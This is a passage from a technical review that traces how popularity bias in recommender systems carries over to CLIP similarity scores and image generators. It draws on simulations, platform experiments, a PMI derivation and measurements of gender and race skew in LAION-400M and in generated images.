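A quarter of the full weight was enough to produce the entire gain in views found. Higher weights improved the order within the lists but removed a large part of the catalog from them. Repeat views counted as successes, so the figures may differ for a system meant to help people discover new things.

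### Loops in simulation

A recommender's lists influence what people choose, and those choices become training data for the next version. Most studies of this feedback loop use simulated users, because outside researchers rarely have access to a live platform.

Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of recommendation on MovieLens 1M. In each round they trained a recommender, produced a list for every user, simulated the user's choice with a preference for films near the top, and added the chosen film to that user's history with an estimated rating. They tried a method based on similar users, an embedding model called BPR, and a list of the most popular films.

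In their formula, a round that adds K new choices to D existing ratings raises the data's average popularity by Kθ/(D + K), where θ is how much more popular the recommended films are, on average, than the films in the data. With a million ratings, 6,040 new choices and a gap of 500 ratings per film, the average rises by about 3 ratings in one round. The formula assumes that θ stays positive, so it describes how a bias accumulates but doesn't prove that one exists.

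In the simulation, the average popularity of the recommended films rose for all three methods, most steeply for BPR, and the share of the catalog that appeared in any list fell. Women, who gave only a quarter of the ratings, drifted further from their original mix of genres than men did. Their profiles moved toward the average of all users, which men's ratings dominated, and the difference between the two groups shrank sharply. The simulation could not change women's actual tastes, only the system's record of them.

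It is hard to tell from this how much of the convergence was harmful, because people with similar tastes should get similar lists. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, addressed this by simulating communities of 100 users. They set how much each user would enjoy each item and included an ideal recommender that knew those values. An item's position on the list also affected users' choices, with tenth place carrying about 16% of the weight of first place. They measured the similarity between two users as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen.

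After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender and then returned to the ideal level. With retraining at each of 90 steps, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, with no matching gain in enjoyment. Users whose behavior had converged most with that of their nearest neighbor tended to enjoy their choices less. Embedding models and systems that match item descriptions to users made users about equally alike, but the embedding models concentrated consumption on fewer items, so a single measure of homogenization can miss popularity bias.

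Newer simulations use more realistic data and give less uniform results. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records and simulated eight recommenders for 24 monthly rounds, varying how often users followed the recommendations from never to always. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item is equally popular and approaches 1 if a few items take everything. On the Amazon data, the coefficient for the worst recommender was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everyone did. On Last.fm, the changes were small. In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time and seemed to be leveling off.

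The variety of each simulated user's choices fell over time at every rate of recommender use, including zero. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop, but some of the decline probably comes from their assumption that users choosing without the recommender pick mostly popular items and items they have chosen before.

### Experiments on real platforms

Experiments with real customers show that recommendations can increase the variety of items each person buys while reducing the variety bought by customers as a group. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, an early modeling paper, predicted this. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) illustrate the effect in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* with four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Each user's variety doubles, but nobody consumes C or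 D anymore.

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested the prediction with about 1.1 million visitors to the Canadian website of a large retailer over two weeks in 2013. Most saw no recommendations, and the others saw either "people who viewed this also viewed" or the equivalent for purchases. Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales. With purchase-based recommendations, the five best-selling product subcategories took 14.5% of purchases, against 10.0% without any recommendations. The variety of products each person bought showed no clear overall change, but among movie buyers it rose while total movie sales became more concentrated. Less popular products also sold more in absolute terms, but their market share fell because popular products gained even more.

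The Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues found the reverse. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service saw a shelf of ten podcasts. One group saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country, and the other saw podcasts personalized to the music they played. Personalization raised podcast streams by 28.9%. The variety of podcast categories across all users rose by 5.96%, while the average listener's variety fell by 11.51%. The last figure is less certain because the comparison includes only people who played a podcast, and personalization drew in listeners who otherwise wouldn't have played any.

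Newer experiments also suggest that recommenders don't always favor hits. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied 8.5 million Netflix users and found that improving the recommender moved viewing from the biggest hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles. Viewing of the most obscure titles changed little. All the researchers worked at Netflix, which has an interest in this result, but the finding fits Lin and colleagues' account, in which a model that learns more of the smaller layers should depend less on popularity. In a randomized experiment on the Chinese platform WeChat, Huang (2025) found that algorithmic recommendations increased users' engagement with novel articles more than cues from friends did.

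Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each experiment used as its comparison.

| Experiment | Recommender tested | Comparison | Concentration across users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar | Collaborative filtering | No recommendations | Rose |
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalized podcasts | Podcasts popular with the user's demographic group | Fell |
| Aridor and colleagues | Improved Netflix recommender | Less advanced Netflix recommender | Fell |

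A personalized list can be less concentrated on popular items than a list of hits, but more concentrated than what people would find without any list. The effect of recommendations can also depend on what is measured. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a field study in which collaborative filtering increased the variety of products people viewed but had no significant effect on the variety they bought.

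These experiments do not confirm the long feedback loops in the simulations. The retailer retrained its recommender every three days, but only for two weeks, and Spotify did not update its lists during the test. In the Spotify experiment, the personalized shelf did seem to affect what people played elsewhere in the app, which is one necessary step of a loop.

### What carries over to image generators

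If we treat the prompt as the user and the possible images as the items, image generation meets three conditions for popularity bias. The training data are skewed because the web has many more pictures of some subjects than others. Models such as CLIP score images by comparing vectors. Generated images can also enter later training data, but this feedback is slower and less direct than a click record because someone must first post the images and a developer must collect them.

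The popularity term in the scores may not carry over to contrastively trained models. Cheng's model learned it because the training objective depended on each item's full probability. Contrastive training draws its wrong answers from the data, so common images also appear more often as wrong answers, which in theory cancels the term. In practice, the term may not cancel fully, particularly if the model's vectors are too short or its training too brief to capture unusual requests.

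Personalization mostly doesn't apply to image generators. Variety across Spotify users rose because different people got different lists. A generator that has no information about its users samples from the same distribution for everyone who types "a nurse", much as a hit chart shows everyone the same songs, so it lacks this source of variety unless people write different prompts.

Image generators also have no fixed catalog, so researchers cannot count how many of the possible images are ever shown, as they can with a recommender's 3,706 films. A new image has no popularity of its own, so researchers have to count types of image, such as portraits or pictures of women. The result depends on which types they choose and how accurately they label the images.

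Recommender research also suggests a way to distinguish two causes of skew. Suppose men are 60% of all the people in a training set, women are 80% of its nurses, and men are 90% of its engineers. A system that counts overall popularity twice multiplies the odds of a man by 1.5 for every prompt. It would draw 73% of nurses as women and 93% of engineers as men, which weakens one stereotype and strengthens the other. A system that favors the most likely result for each prompt, for example by squaring the odds, would draw 94% of nurses as women and 99% of engineers as men. The default toward men that Girrbach and colleagues found across occupations looks more like the first pattern. Stereotype amplification in both directions would point to the second, which requires no popularity term.

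## What an ideal image-text similarity score rewards

In theory, contrastive training cancels the popularity term that Cheng derived for recommenders, leaving a score that rewards images for being distinctive of a caption, whether or not they are common.

### From the loss to the score

Let s(x, y) be the similarity score of image x and text y after CLIP has multiplied it by its scale factor. For a batch of N pairs, the InfoNCE loss is

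L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ { log [exp s(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(xₖ, yᵢ)] + log [exp s(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(xᵢ, yₖ)] }

The first logarithm compares caption yᵢ with every image in the batch, and the second compares image xᵢ with every caption.

The best possible score follows from Bayes' rule. Let p(x) be the share of image x among all images in the data, and p(x|y) its share among the images that come with text y. The model receives a caption y and N images. The image that came with the caption is a random draw from p(x|y), and the others are random draws from p(x). If image k came with the caption, the probability of getting exactly these images is p(xₖ|y) times the product of p(xᵢ) for all the others. Dividing this by the product of all N values of p(xᵢ), which is the same whichever image came with the caption, gives p(xₖ|y)/p(xₖ). The correct probability that image k came with the caption is therefore its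 ratio divided by the sum of the ratios for all N images.

The model calculates its own probability in the same way, but with exp s(xₖ, y) in place of the ratio. A loss based on the logarithm of a probability is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities are the correct ones. This happens when exp s is proportional to the ratio:

s(x, y) = log [p(x|y) / p(x)] + c(y)

The term c(y) can be any number that depends only on the caption. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) point out that a loss with only this half leaves c(y) free, so the scores of different captions are not comparable. CLIP's loss also has the other half, which by the same argument requires s(x, y) = log [p(y|x) / p(y)] + c′(x). Both ratios equal p(x, y) / [p(x)p(y)], so c(y) must equal c′(x) for every image and caption, which is possible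 only if both are the same constant. The ideal score is then pointwise mutual information plus a constant, which is the result Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) give for CLIP's loss in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*.

The ratio p(x|y)/p(x) equals p(y|x)/p(y), and p(y) is the same for every image a developer ranks for one prompt. The ideal score therefore ranks the images by p(y|x), the probability that an image has that caption, regardless of how popular each type of image is overall.

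Suppose head-and-shoulders portraits make up 40% of both nurse photos and all photos of people. Their ratio is 1, and their score, leaving out the constant, is log 1 = 0. Photos of someone drawing blood make up 5% of nurse photos but only 0.1% of all photos of people, so their ratio is 50 and their score is about 3.9. The ideal score ranks the blood-drawing scene above the portrait, although portraits are eight times as common among nurse photos. A system that kept only the highest-scoring pictures would produce many pictures of needles and uniforms, so its output would be homogenized, but without popularity bias.

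### The popularity term in recommenders

Recommender researchers reached the same formula because they noticed its effect on popular items. *Don't recommend the obvious* (Pellegrini, Zhao and Murray, 2022) starts from the observation that the most likely next film for almost anyone is a hit. In one version of the MovieLens data, *Toy Story* is about 60,000 times as popular as a film at the bottom of the list. If training draws its wrong answers evenly from the whole catalog, the ideal score is log p(i|u), the log probability that user u picks item i. If it draws them in proportion to popularity, the ideal score is log [p(i|u)/p(i)]. This is Cheng's formula for next-item recommenders without the popularity term.

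An experiment on MovieLens 1M tested the difference by retraining an existing recommender to estimate the ratio. The 3,416 films were ranked by popularity, with 1 as the most popular. The average rank of the top ten recommendations was 528 before the change and 973 or 1,082 after it, depending on the method. For one user, the suggested films had 700 to 1,700 ratings before the change and 220 to 700 after it. The retrained models also found users' next films more often, but the test hid each film among mostly popular ones, which favors the ratio by design. The experiment shows that the ratio makes recommendations less popular, but it is weaker evidence that users would prefer them.

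Many companies want the popularity term back, since a popular item is a good guess for the next click. Their training often uses in-batch negatives, meaning that the items other users chose serve as the wrong answers, as captions and images do in CLIP. Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the LogQ Correction*, describe the usual remedy. If Q(i) is the probability that item i appears in a batch, the developer puts s(u, i) − log Q(i) into the loss instead of s(u, i). At the optimum,

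s(u, i) − log Q(i) = log [p(i|u) / Q(i)] + constant

The two log Q(i) terms cancel, leaving s(u, i) = log p(i|u) + constant. When the system makes recommendations, it uses s without the subtraction, so popularity counts again. Khrylchenko and colleagues list Google, Pinterest, ByteDance and Kuaishou among the companies that use this *logQ correction*. *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations* describes a version Google applied to YouTube, where the system searches tens of millions of videos. The usual formula is slightly wrong because it treats the right answer as a random draw, although it is always in the batch. Khrylchenko and colleagues' revised version gave better results on both public and company data.

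CLIP's loss contains no such correction. Adding one would be hard because most web images are unique, so a developer would first have to decide which types of image to count.

Some researchers consider the missing term an advantage. *On the Effectiveness of Sampled Softmax Loss for Item Recommendation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives the score of an item that a user has chosen. With many wrong answers per right one, this score falls with the logarithm of the item's popularity, so an item ten times as popular scores 2.3 lower (the natural log of 10).

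Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning for Debiased Candidate Generation in Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, connect the loss to *inverse propensity weighting*, a statistical method for correcting unequal exposure. If a shop shows one item to 1,000 people and 50 click, then shows another to 100 people and 20 click, the first item gets more clicks, but dividing by exposure gives it a rate of 5%, against 20% for the second. Zhou and colleagues proved that the contrastive loss has the same optimum as a loss with this weighting, provided that each item appears as a wrong answer as often as the old system showed it. In practice, they used clicks as a stand-in for exposure. The method was deployed on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, and the team reports that it greatly reduced the tendency of popular items to become still more popular.

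This reading applies only partly to images. An image type's share of the web depends on how often its subject occurs, how often people photograph it and how often they post the photographs. Dividing by p(x) corrects for all three, but only in the type's overall share. If half of all nurses were men and picture editors chose women for 80% of nurse photos, the skew would be in p(x|y), and dividing by p(x) would not remove it.

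### Nurses and chess players

Suppose women appear in 80% of nurse photos and 50% of all photos of people in one dataset. Suppose also that men appear in 60% of chess player photos and 70% of all photos of people in another.

| Caption | Person shown | Share of the caption's photos | Share of all photos of people | Ratio | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Woman | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | log 1.6 = 0.47 |
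| Nurse | Man | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | log 0.4 = −0.92 |
| Chess player | Woman | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | log 1.33 = 0.29 |
| Chess player | Man | 60% | 70% | 0.86 | log 0.86 = −0.15 |

The ideal score favors distinctive associations, which are sometimes also the most common ones. For nurses, it favors pictures of women, which matches both the majority in the data and the stereotype. It also favors pictures of women for chess players, even though most chess players in the data are men, because women are more common among chess players than in the rest of the data.

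Counting pictures without people would change the ratios in the table but not the relative difference between women and men. For example, if only half of all pictures showed people, every ratio would double.

The ratio for a type is an average over all its pictures. A random photo of a woman is four times as likely to be a nurse photo as a random photo of a man, but most photos of either sex show people who are obviously not nurses. When a generator draws pictures for the prompt "a nurse", nearly all the candidates already look like nurses, and the person's sex affects the ideal score only if it still helps predict the caption.

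Suppose web authors use the word "nurse" for 60% of photos of women in hospital scrubs and 30% of photos of men in scrubs, whom they more often call doctors or surgeons. Among these photos, the ratio for women would be twice the ratio for men, a gap of log 2, or 0.69. If everyone pictured wore a badge that read "nurse", the gap would be close to zero.

The ideal score for a caption that doesn't mention gender might still differ between men and women, because captions also depend on what people find worth mentioning. By Seshadri and colleagues' counts, 32% of pictures of female mechanics have captions without a gender clue, compared with 70% for male mechanics. If the captions are otherwise alike, the ideal score for a plain caption such as "a photo of a mechanic" is higher for men by log(70/32), or 0.78, even when every picture plainly shows a mechanic. The exact figure applies to LAION,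 but other web captions probably show a similar pattern. A prompt without a gender word would then favor the expected sex because people mention gender more often when it is unexpected.

### A parallel with human stereotypes

Economists have used nearly the same ratio to explain how people form stereotypes. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman, et al., 2016) builds on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea that people judge by *representativeness*. A type t is representative of a group G if p(t|G)/p(t|−G) is high, meaning that t is much more common in G than in a comparison group −G. Representative types come to mind first, so people overestimate how common they are in the group.

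People think of Florida's residents as elderly, although only about 17% are over 65 and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. Florida's age distribution is close to that of the rest of the United States, but differs most in the over-65 bracket. Similarly, people think of the Irish as red-haired, although only about 10% are.

In one version of the model, a person's estimate of how common type t is in group G is proportional to

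p(t|G) × [p(t|G) / p(t|−G)]^θ

θ measures how much representativeness distorts the estimate, and θ = 0 means no distortion. With θ = 1 and all photos of people as the comparison group, a person who saw the invented nurse photos would estimate that 94% show women, when the true share is 80%. For the chess player photos, the estimate would be 51%, when the true share is 40%.

Bordalo and colleagues wrote about human judgment, five years before CLIP, and the parallel with image scores is an inference from the formulas. The two formulas rank types in the same order, because p(t|G)/p(t) rises whenever p(t|G)/p(t|−G) does. They differ slightly because a batch can contain several nurse photos, and CLIP's loss counts all but one of them as wrong answers for a given nurse caption. Jin and Li (2023), in *(Debiased) Contrastive Learning Loss for Recommendation (Technical Report)*, adapt a correction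 that removes the estimated effect of these miscounted photos. With a perfect correction, the ideal ratio would compare nurse photos with photos of everyone else, as in Bordalo and colleagues' formula.

Bordalo and colleagues also prove when a stereotype will be far from typical. If two groups rank the types in the same order of frequency, the most common type cannot be the most representative one for both groups. In the chess example, men are the majority of both chess players and people in general, so they can be distinctive of only one group, which is people in general. If the order is reversed, the most common type is also the most representative for each group, as in their example of blond Swedes and dark-haired Europeans.

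The comparison group matters as much as the group itself. In a laboratory experiment, Bordalo and colleagues kept a group of everyday objects the same but changed the group shown next to it, and participants' estimates moved toward whatever had become distinctive. The ideal image score would change in the same way. If women appeared in 90% of all photos of people instead of 50%, and the nurse photos stayed the same, the ratio would be 2 for men and 0.89 for women, so pictures of male nurses would rank first.

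The ideal score differs from human estimates in how much common types count. The formula for human estimates starts from the true share p(t|G), so a common type keeps much of its weight. Suppose 10% of Irish people and 2% of everyone else have red hair. With θ = 1, the formula predicts that a person would estimate that 38% of Irish people are red-haired. The ideal score leaves out the true share, so it would rank red hair above all the other colors combined. A system that picked only the highest-scoring picture of an Irish person would show red hair every time unless some other feature outweighed it. Human stereotypes also depend on things the score leaves out, such as how recently or how often someone has seen a type.

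### How far real training can follow the formula

The derivation describes a model that can assign any score to any pair, but CLIP has to compute its scores from vectors of a fixed length. Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons why actual scores miss the optimum. Training may settle on an imperfect solution, and vectors of limited size cannot reproduce every possible table of PMI values. One problem is that the model represents each caption as a single point, even though "a photo of dogs" fits a vast range of pictures and "a photo of poodles" fits only part of that range. Uesaka and colleagues propose giving each caption several weighted points instead.

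The limited range of cosine similarity is a less serious obstacle than it seems. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, while the PMI of an image and a text that never occur together is minus infinity. Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024), in *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, use this mismatch to argue against explaining contrastive learning by mutual information. But CLIP can multiply its cosines by up to 100, giving scores from −100 to 100. Among 400 million pairs, the PMI of a pair that does occur cannot be above about 20, the natural logarithm of 400 million. The number of dimensions in the vectors is probably the tighter limit and, as in recommenders, could leave the score partly dependent on popularity.

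Small errors also matter more than they might appear to. At a scale factor of 100, the gap between women and men in the nurse example, log 4 or 1.39, is only 0.014 in cosine similarity. If the model scored women 0.007 too low and men 0.007 too high, the preference would disappear. Uesaka and colleagues prove that if every score is within Δ of the ideal, the average loss in a later classification task changes by at most 2Δ. Small errors therefore add little to the average classification loss, but errors of up to Δ can still reverse the order of any two images whose ideal scores differ by less than 2Δ.

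Batch size, however, does not change the ideal score. With two or more candidates, the best score is still proportional to the same ratio after exponentiation. Batch size does limit how well the loss measures mutual information, the average PMI over all true pairs. Ryu and colleagues show that this estimate cannot exceed log K, where K is the number of candidates. For CLIP's batches of 32,768, the cap is 15 bits. The estimate is too low even below the cap. If the true value is 2 bits, the estimate can reach at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64.

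Researchers disagree about whether PMI explains what contrastive models learn. Bizeul and colleagues accept that PMI minimizes the loss but deny that mutual information is why the method works. They found that the bounded cosine gives better results than an unbounded dot product, although the dot product matches PMI better. Ryu and colleagues found some support for this argument, since estimating mutual information more accurately did not give more useful vectors. They still conclude that contrastive learning is best described as finding vectors whose dot products approximate PMI.

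Bizeul and colleagues propose instead that training pulls pictures with the same content into tight clusters and discards differences of style, such as color and orientation. If CLIP did this completely, all pictures of nurses would get the same score, and the score would favor neither women nor men. Their own tests suggest that training is unlikely to discard a person's sex. On a dataset of celebrity faces, a classifier could still predict gender from one contrastive model's vectors with 94% accuracy, compared with 84% for an untrained network. Their models learned from altered copies of the same image, without captions. CLIP is even more likely to keep information about a person's sex, because many captions mention it.

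Larger models should come closer to the ideal. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that different networks converge on similar representations as they grow, and that for a family of contrastive models the similarity between representations converges to PMI. Their proof assumes that each observation preserves all the information about the event behind it, but a caption such as "a nurse" does not. They predict from the hypothesis that larger models will amplify bias less, because their biases will match those in the data more accurately.

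A similarity score that matches the data exactly can still rate women and men differently. An infinitely large model trained on the invented nurse photos would score women log 1.6 and men log 0.4. Ranking a generator's pictures by that score could raise women's share above the 80% in the data.

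## What real CLIP scores learn from web data

The ideal score for a picture and a text depends only on how often such pictures and texts occur together. To check how closely a real model follows that rule, researchers need to know who appears in its training images and with which words. OpenAI has not released the data it used to train CLIP, so most of the evidence comes from LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million captioned web images that other developers have used to train CLIP models.

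### Counting the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues labeled the people in LAION-400M, using the 91% of its images that were still online when they downloaded the dataset in 2022. An object detector drew 277 million boxes around people. The team discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size, and kept 199,931,986 boxes in about 107.5 million images. A person checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10% the detector boxed something that was not a person, and in 7.5% it missed someone.

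For the gender labels, three vision-language models sorted 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. The team used 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed to train a classifier, which then labeled the whole dataset. The classifier correctly labeled 97.2% of held-out boxes, and 95% and 90% of the pictures in two other datasets with human labels. The team attributes the 90% to mistakes in that dataset's labels. A second classifier, for perceived race or ethnicity, reached 87.4%.

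Two people then labeled 648 images by hand. The gender classifier never confused a man with a woman in this sample, but it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden, which can make the counts look more stereotyped than the pictures are. On race, the classifier agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, with Cohen's kappa values (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.64 and 0.65.

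About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. White people make up about 28%, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label. In images whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words, men's share is 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole, Black people's is 51% higher, Middle Eastern people's is 206% higher, and white people's is 22% lower.

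### How much of the bias the data predict

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether a model's associations follow the counts. They used 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "client", and 356 words from a second list. Every word appears at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the images that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women.

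One measure of CLIP's gender bias compares each word's text vector with a set of pictures of women and a set of pictures of men. The bias is the average cosine with the women's pictures minus the average cosine with the men's, divided by the standard deviation of all the cosines. A value of 0 means the word is, on average, equally close to both sets.

A linear fit to the training data across 2,261 words explained 71% of the variance in the bias of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M when the comparison pictures came from the same dataset. It explained 57% and 64% with two other sets of pictures, and the pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The team then generated 742,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and counted how many of the images with one person showed a woman. The training data explained 64% of the variance for version 1.1 and 63%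 for version 1.4.

Not all of the remaining 29% to 43% for CLIP comes from the model, since changing only the comparison pictures moved the result by 14 points. A word can also pick up an association indirectly, from other words that often appear beside it. The line fits broad differences better than fine ones. Nearly all of 59 crime words lean male both in the data and in CLIP, but the data only weakly predict which of them lean furthest. Results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

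### A good fit can hide amplification or its opposite

The variance explained shows how well the data predict a model's bias, but not whether the bias is larger than in the data. Two imaginary generators make the difference clear:

| Women in the training images | Women drawn by generator A | Women drawn by generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 95% | 65% |

Generator A amplifies every skew in the data and generator B halves it, but the data explain 100% of the variance in both. Both generators inherited their bias from the data, and they differ only in the slope of the line relating their skew to the skew in the data.

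Even the slope would not show whether CLIP amplifies the bias in its training data, because a difference between cosines can't be compared directly with a percentage of images. Stable Diffusion's output can be, since it is also measured as a percentage of images. Girrbach and colleagues read its plot as an S-shaped curve, which indicates amplification because the gender shares in generated images are closer to 0% or 100% than those in the data. But many words that appeared mostly with images of women in the data still produced mostly images of men. The generator therefore exaggerated male majorities and often reversed female ones, much like the newer generators in the same group's audit of occupations.

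The study doesn't report the size of this effect, and some of it may not come from the generator. The counts include captions that mention gender, which make the data look more balanced than they are for a plain prompt. The team also used different tools to label the generated people and the training images. A more flexible curve explained only one to three percentage points more variance than the straight line, so the bend is modest compared with the scatter around the curve.

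CLIP's own curve also bends, with an especially strong lean for the most male-associated words, but the ideal score would do the same. If women and men were equally common overall, the ideal gap between their scores would be roughly the logarithm of the odds that a picture shows a woman, which is 0 for a word whose pictures are 50% women, −1.39 for 20% and −2.94 for 5%. The gap changes more between 20% and 5% than between 50% and 20%, so a steep rise at the extreme doesn't show that CLIP has exaggerated the skew.

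However, CLIP departs from the ideal score for words whose pictures are split about evenly between women and men. Women are about 45% of the LAION figures labeled as either women or men, so an evenly split word is slightly more associated with women than the average word is, and its ideal score would lean slightly toward women. CLIP tended to lean toward men. Pictures of men may score higher with texts in general, which would resemble the popularity term in recommenders. The evidence is indirect, since the comparison pictures of men and women may also differ in ways other than gender.

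Girrbach and colleagues review audits with broadly similar results. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether CLIP scored a face closer to "a photo of a person" or to a description naming a demographic group. The plain description scored higher most often for white, male and middle-aged people. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) had CLIP classify 10,000 faces using labels that included crime-related and non-human ones. It assigned the crime labels more often to men and the non-human labels most often to Black people. Adding the label "child" sharply reduced such errors for young people, so the size of a measured bias depends partly on which labels are offered.

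More data has not reliably reduced these associations. Al Sahili and colleagues (2025) compared models of the same size and found more gender bias in one trained on LAION-400M than in OpenAI's CLIP, but more racial bias in OpenAI's. When the LAION dataset grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, the gender skew doubled. Birhane and colleagues (2024) found that the same growth made some large models 65% more likely to label Black men as criminals, while some smaller models became less likely to do so. Huh and colleagues predicted that larger *models* would amplify less, which these results do not directly test. The comparisons all use existing models that differ in several ways. Isolating the effect of the data would require retraining CLIP on a rebalanced version of the same pairs, which Girrbach and colleagues leave to future work.

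### Rare subjects and rare combinations

The ideal score would make rare subjects the easiest to match. Suppose one caption in a million mentions sextants, and pictures of sextants appear only with those captions. Their PMI is then log 1,000,000, or 13.8, compared with 4.6 for a subject that appears in one caption in a hundred. Real models do worse on rare subjects, probably because the training data contains too few examples for them to learn the association.

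Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, cite two earlier studies in which CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose strongly with the concept's frequency in the training data. The same happens in archives. Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, describe earlier work on historical photographs in which CLIP found pictures for "aircraft" and "airstrike" much more reliably than for "war bonds" and "sailboats". Their own study of three collections separates terms whose photographs have dissimilar CLIP vectors from terms whose photographs cluster tightly but lie far from the term's text vector. CLIP did badly on the second kind in every collection, because it can group the pictures but has not learned the word for them.

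Fame has a similar effect in other vision-language models. *Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well more than 30 models could date buildings from 55,546 photographs, using page views to measure popularity. Accuracy was up to 34% higher for famous buildings than for ordinary ones. Page views only approximate the number of training pictures, and a famous building's date is also easier to find in text, so this result is weaker evidence about image-text matching than the archive studies are.

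Qu and Xie studied unusual combinations of common things. They counted how often 21,718 words appeared together in LAION-400M captions and calculated the PMI of each pair. This PMI is between two words, whereas the ideal score is between an image and a text. They then used Flux.1-dev to generate a picture for each of 200,000 pairs, which combined an object or animal that CLIP had to identify with one other thing. CLIP's accuracy correlated strongly with PMI (r = 0.97) and was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation is so high partly because accuracy is averaged over many pictures, and PMI would predict the result for any single picture much less well.

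The generator might have drawn the odd combinations badly, which would also lower CLIP's accuracy. Qu and Xie therefore took real photographs and pasted a small picture of a second object into each, at most a tenth of the photograph's size. The correlation fell to 0.75, and the gap was still 10 points. Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs cut that gap to 1 point but barely changed the results on the generated pictures.

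Unlike the poor results for rare subjects, this effect is roughly what the ideal score would produce. If brooms rarely appear beside camels, a camel is evidence that a picture's caption doesn't mention a broom. Larger models should therefore keep most of the gap, which was 14.8 points in the smallest model tested and 13.4 in the largest. A male nurse or a female mechanic is also an uncommon combination, so CLIP may recognize the occupation less reliably in such pictures, but Qu and Xie did not test this.

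### Cultural artifacts in generated pictures

Generators also seem to struggle with things that are rare in their training data. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested six generators, including DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1, on 300 foods, garments, buildings and other cultural artifacts from 64 countries. One generator drew a bank when the prompt contained only "banku", the name of a Ghanaian dumpling. With "Ghana" added, it drew a man. It drew food only when the prompt also said that banku is a dumpling, and a Ghanaian rater said that the food looked like a generic dumpling.

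The researchers scored this by comparing pictures generated from an artifact's name with pictures generated from its category, such as "dumpling". If the two sets are similar, the generator associates the name with the right category. The similarity was 0.83 for pierogi and 0.49 for banku. People from the artifact's country also rated how likely they would be to find the pictured object there, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. On these ratings, FLUX.1 scored 1.00 for a sombrero and 0.17 for a toquilla, a straw hat from Ecuador. It scored 0.93 for spaghetti and meatballs and 0.46 for saimin, a noodle soup.

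These contrasts look like popularity bias, but Rege and colleagues infer an artifact's rarity from the similarity score itself, not from how often it appears in training data. At least one example doesn't fit that explanation well. Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of chicken biryani scored 0.31 and its pictures of omurice, a Japanese omelet, scored 0.83, although biryani is probably photographed more often. The score also correlated only moderately, at 0.30 to 0.38 across three generators, with people's ratings of how closely the pictures resembled real ones. A direct test would compare the scores with caption counts, as Qu and Xie did for word pairs.

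### Hubs

Some images, called *hubs*, match almost any text, while *antihubs* appear in almost no text's search results. Researchers find both by searching a collection with many texts and counting how often each image appears in the top k results. If the scores work well, the counts are fairly even, because each image is the right answer for only a few texts. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, ran this test with CLIP on COCO, a standard dataset of captioned photographs, and found that one image came first for 162 captions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeighborRetr*, found that the images CLIP retrieved most often were mostly irrelevant to the texts, while many other images seldom appeared in any text's top 15.

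Part of the cause is geometric. For vectors of length 1, an image's average cosine with a set of texts is the dot product of its vector with the average text vector, so an image that points toward the average text is fairly close to the texts on average. *Balance Act* (Wang, Jian and Xue, 2023) proves a version of this for distances, showing that points near the center of the data are more likely to become hubs, both for their own kind of data and for another kind.

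Hubs can form even if no item is popular. In *GICDM* (2026), they appear among 20,000 points drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, and become more pronounced as the number of dimensions grows. They also appear in models trained only on images, without captions. With DINOv2, one such model, the top 1% of ImageNet photographs appear among other pictures' five nearest neighbors more than four times as often as the average photograph, and 10% of the photographs never appear there.

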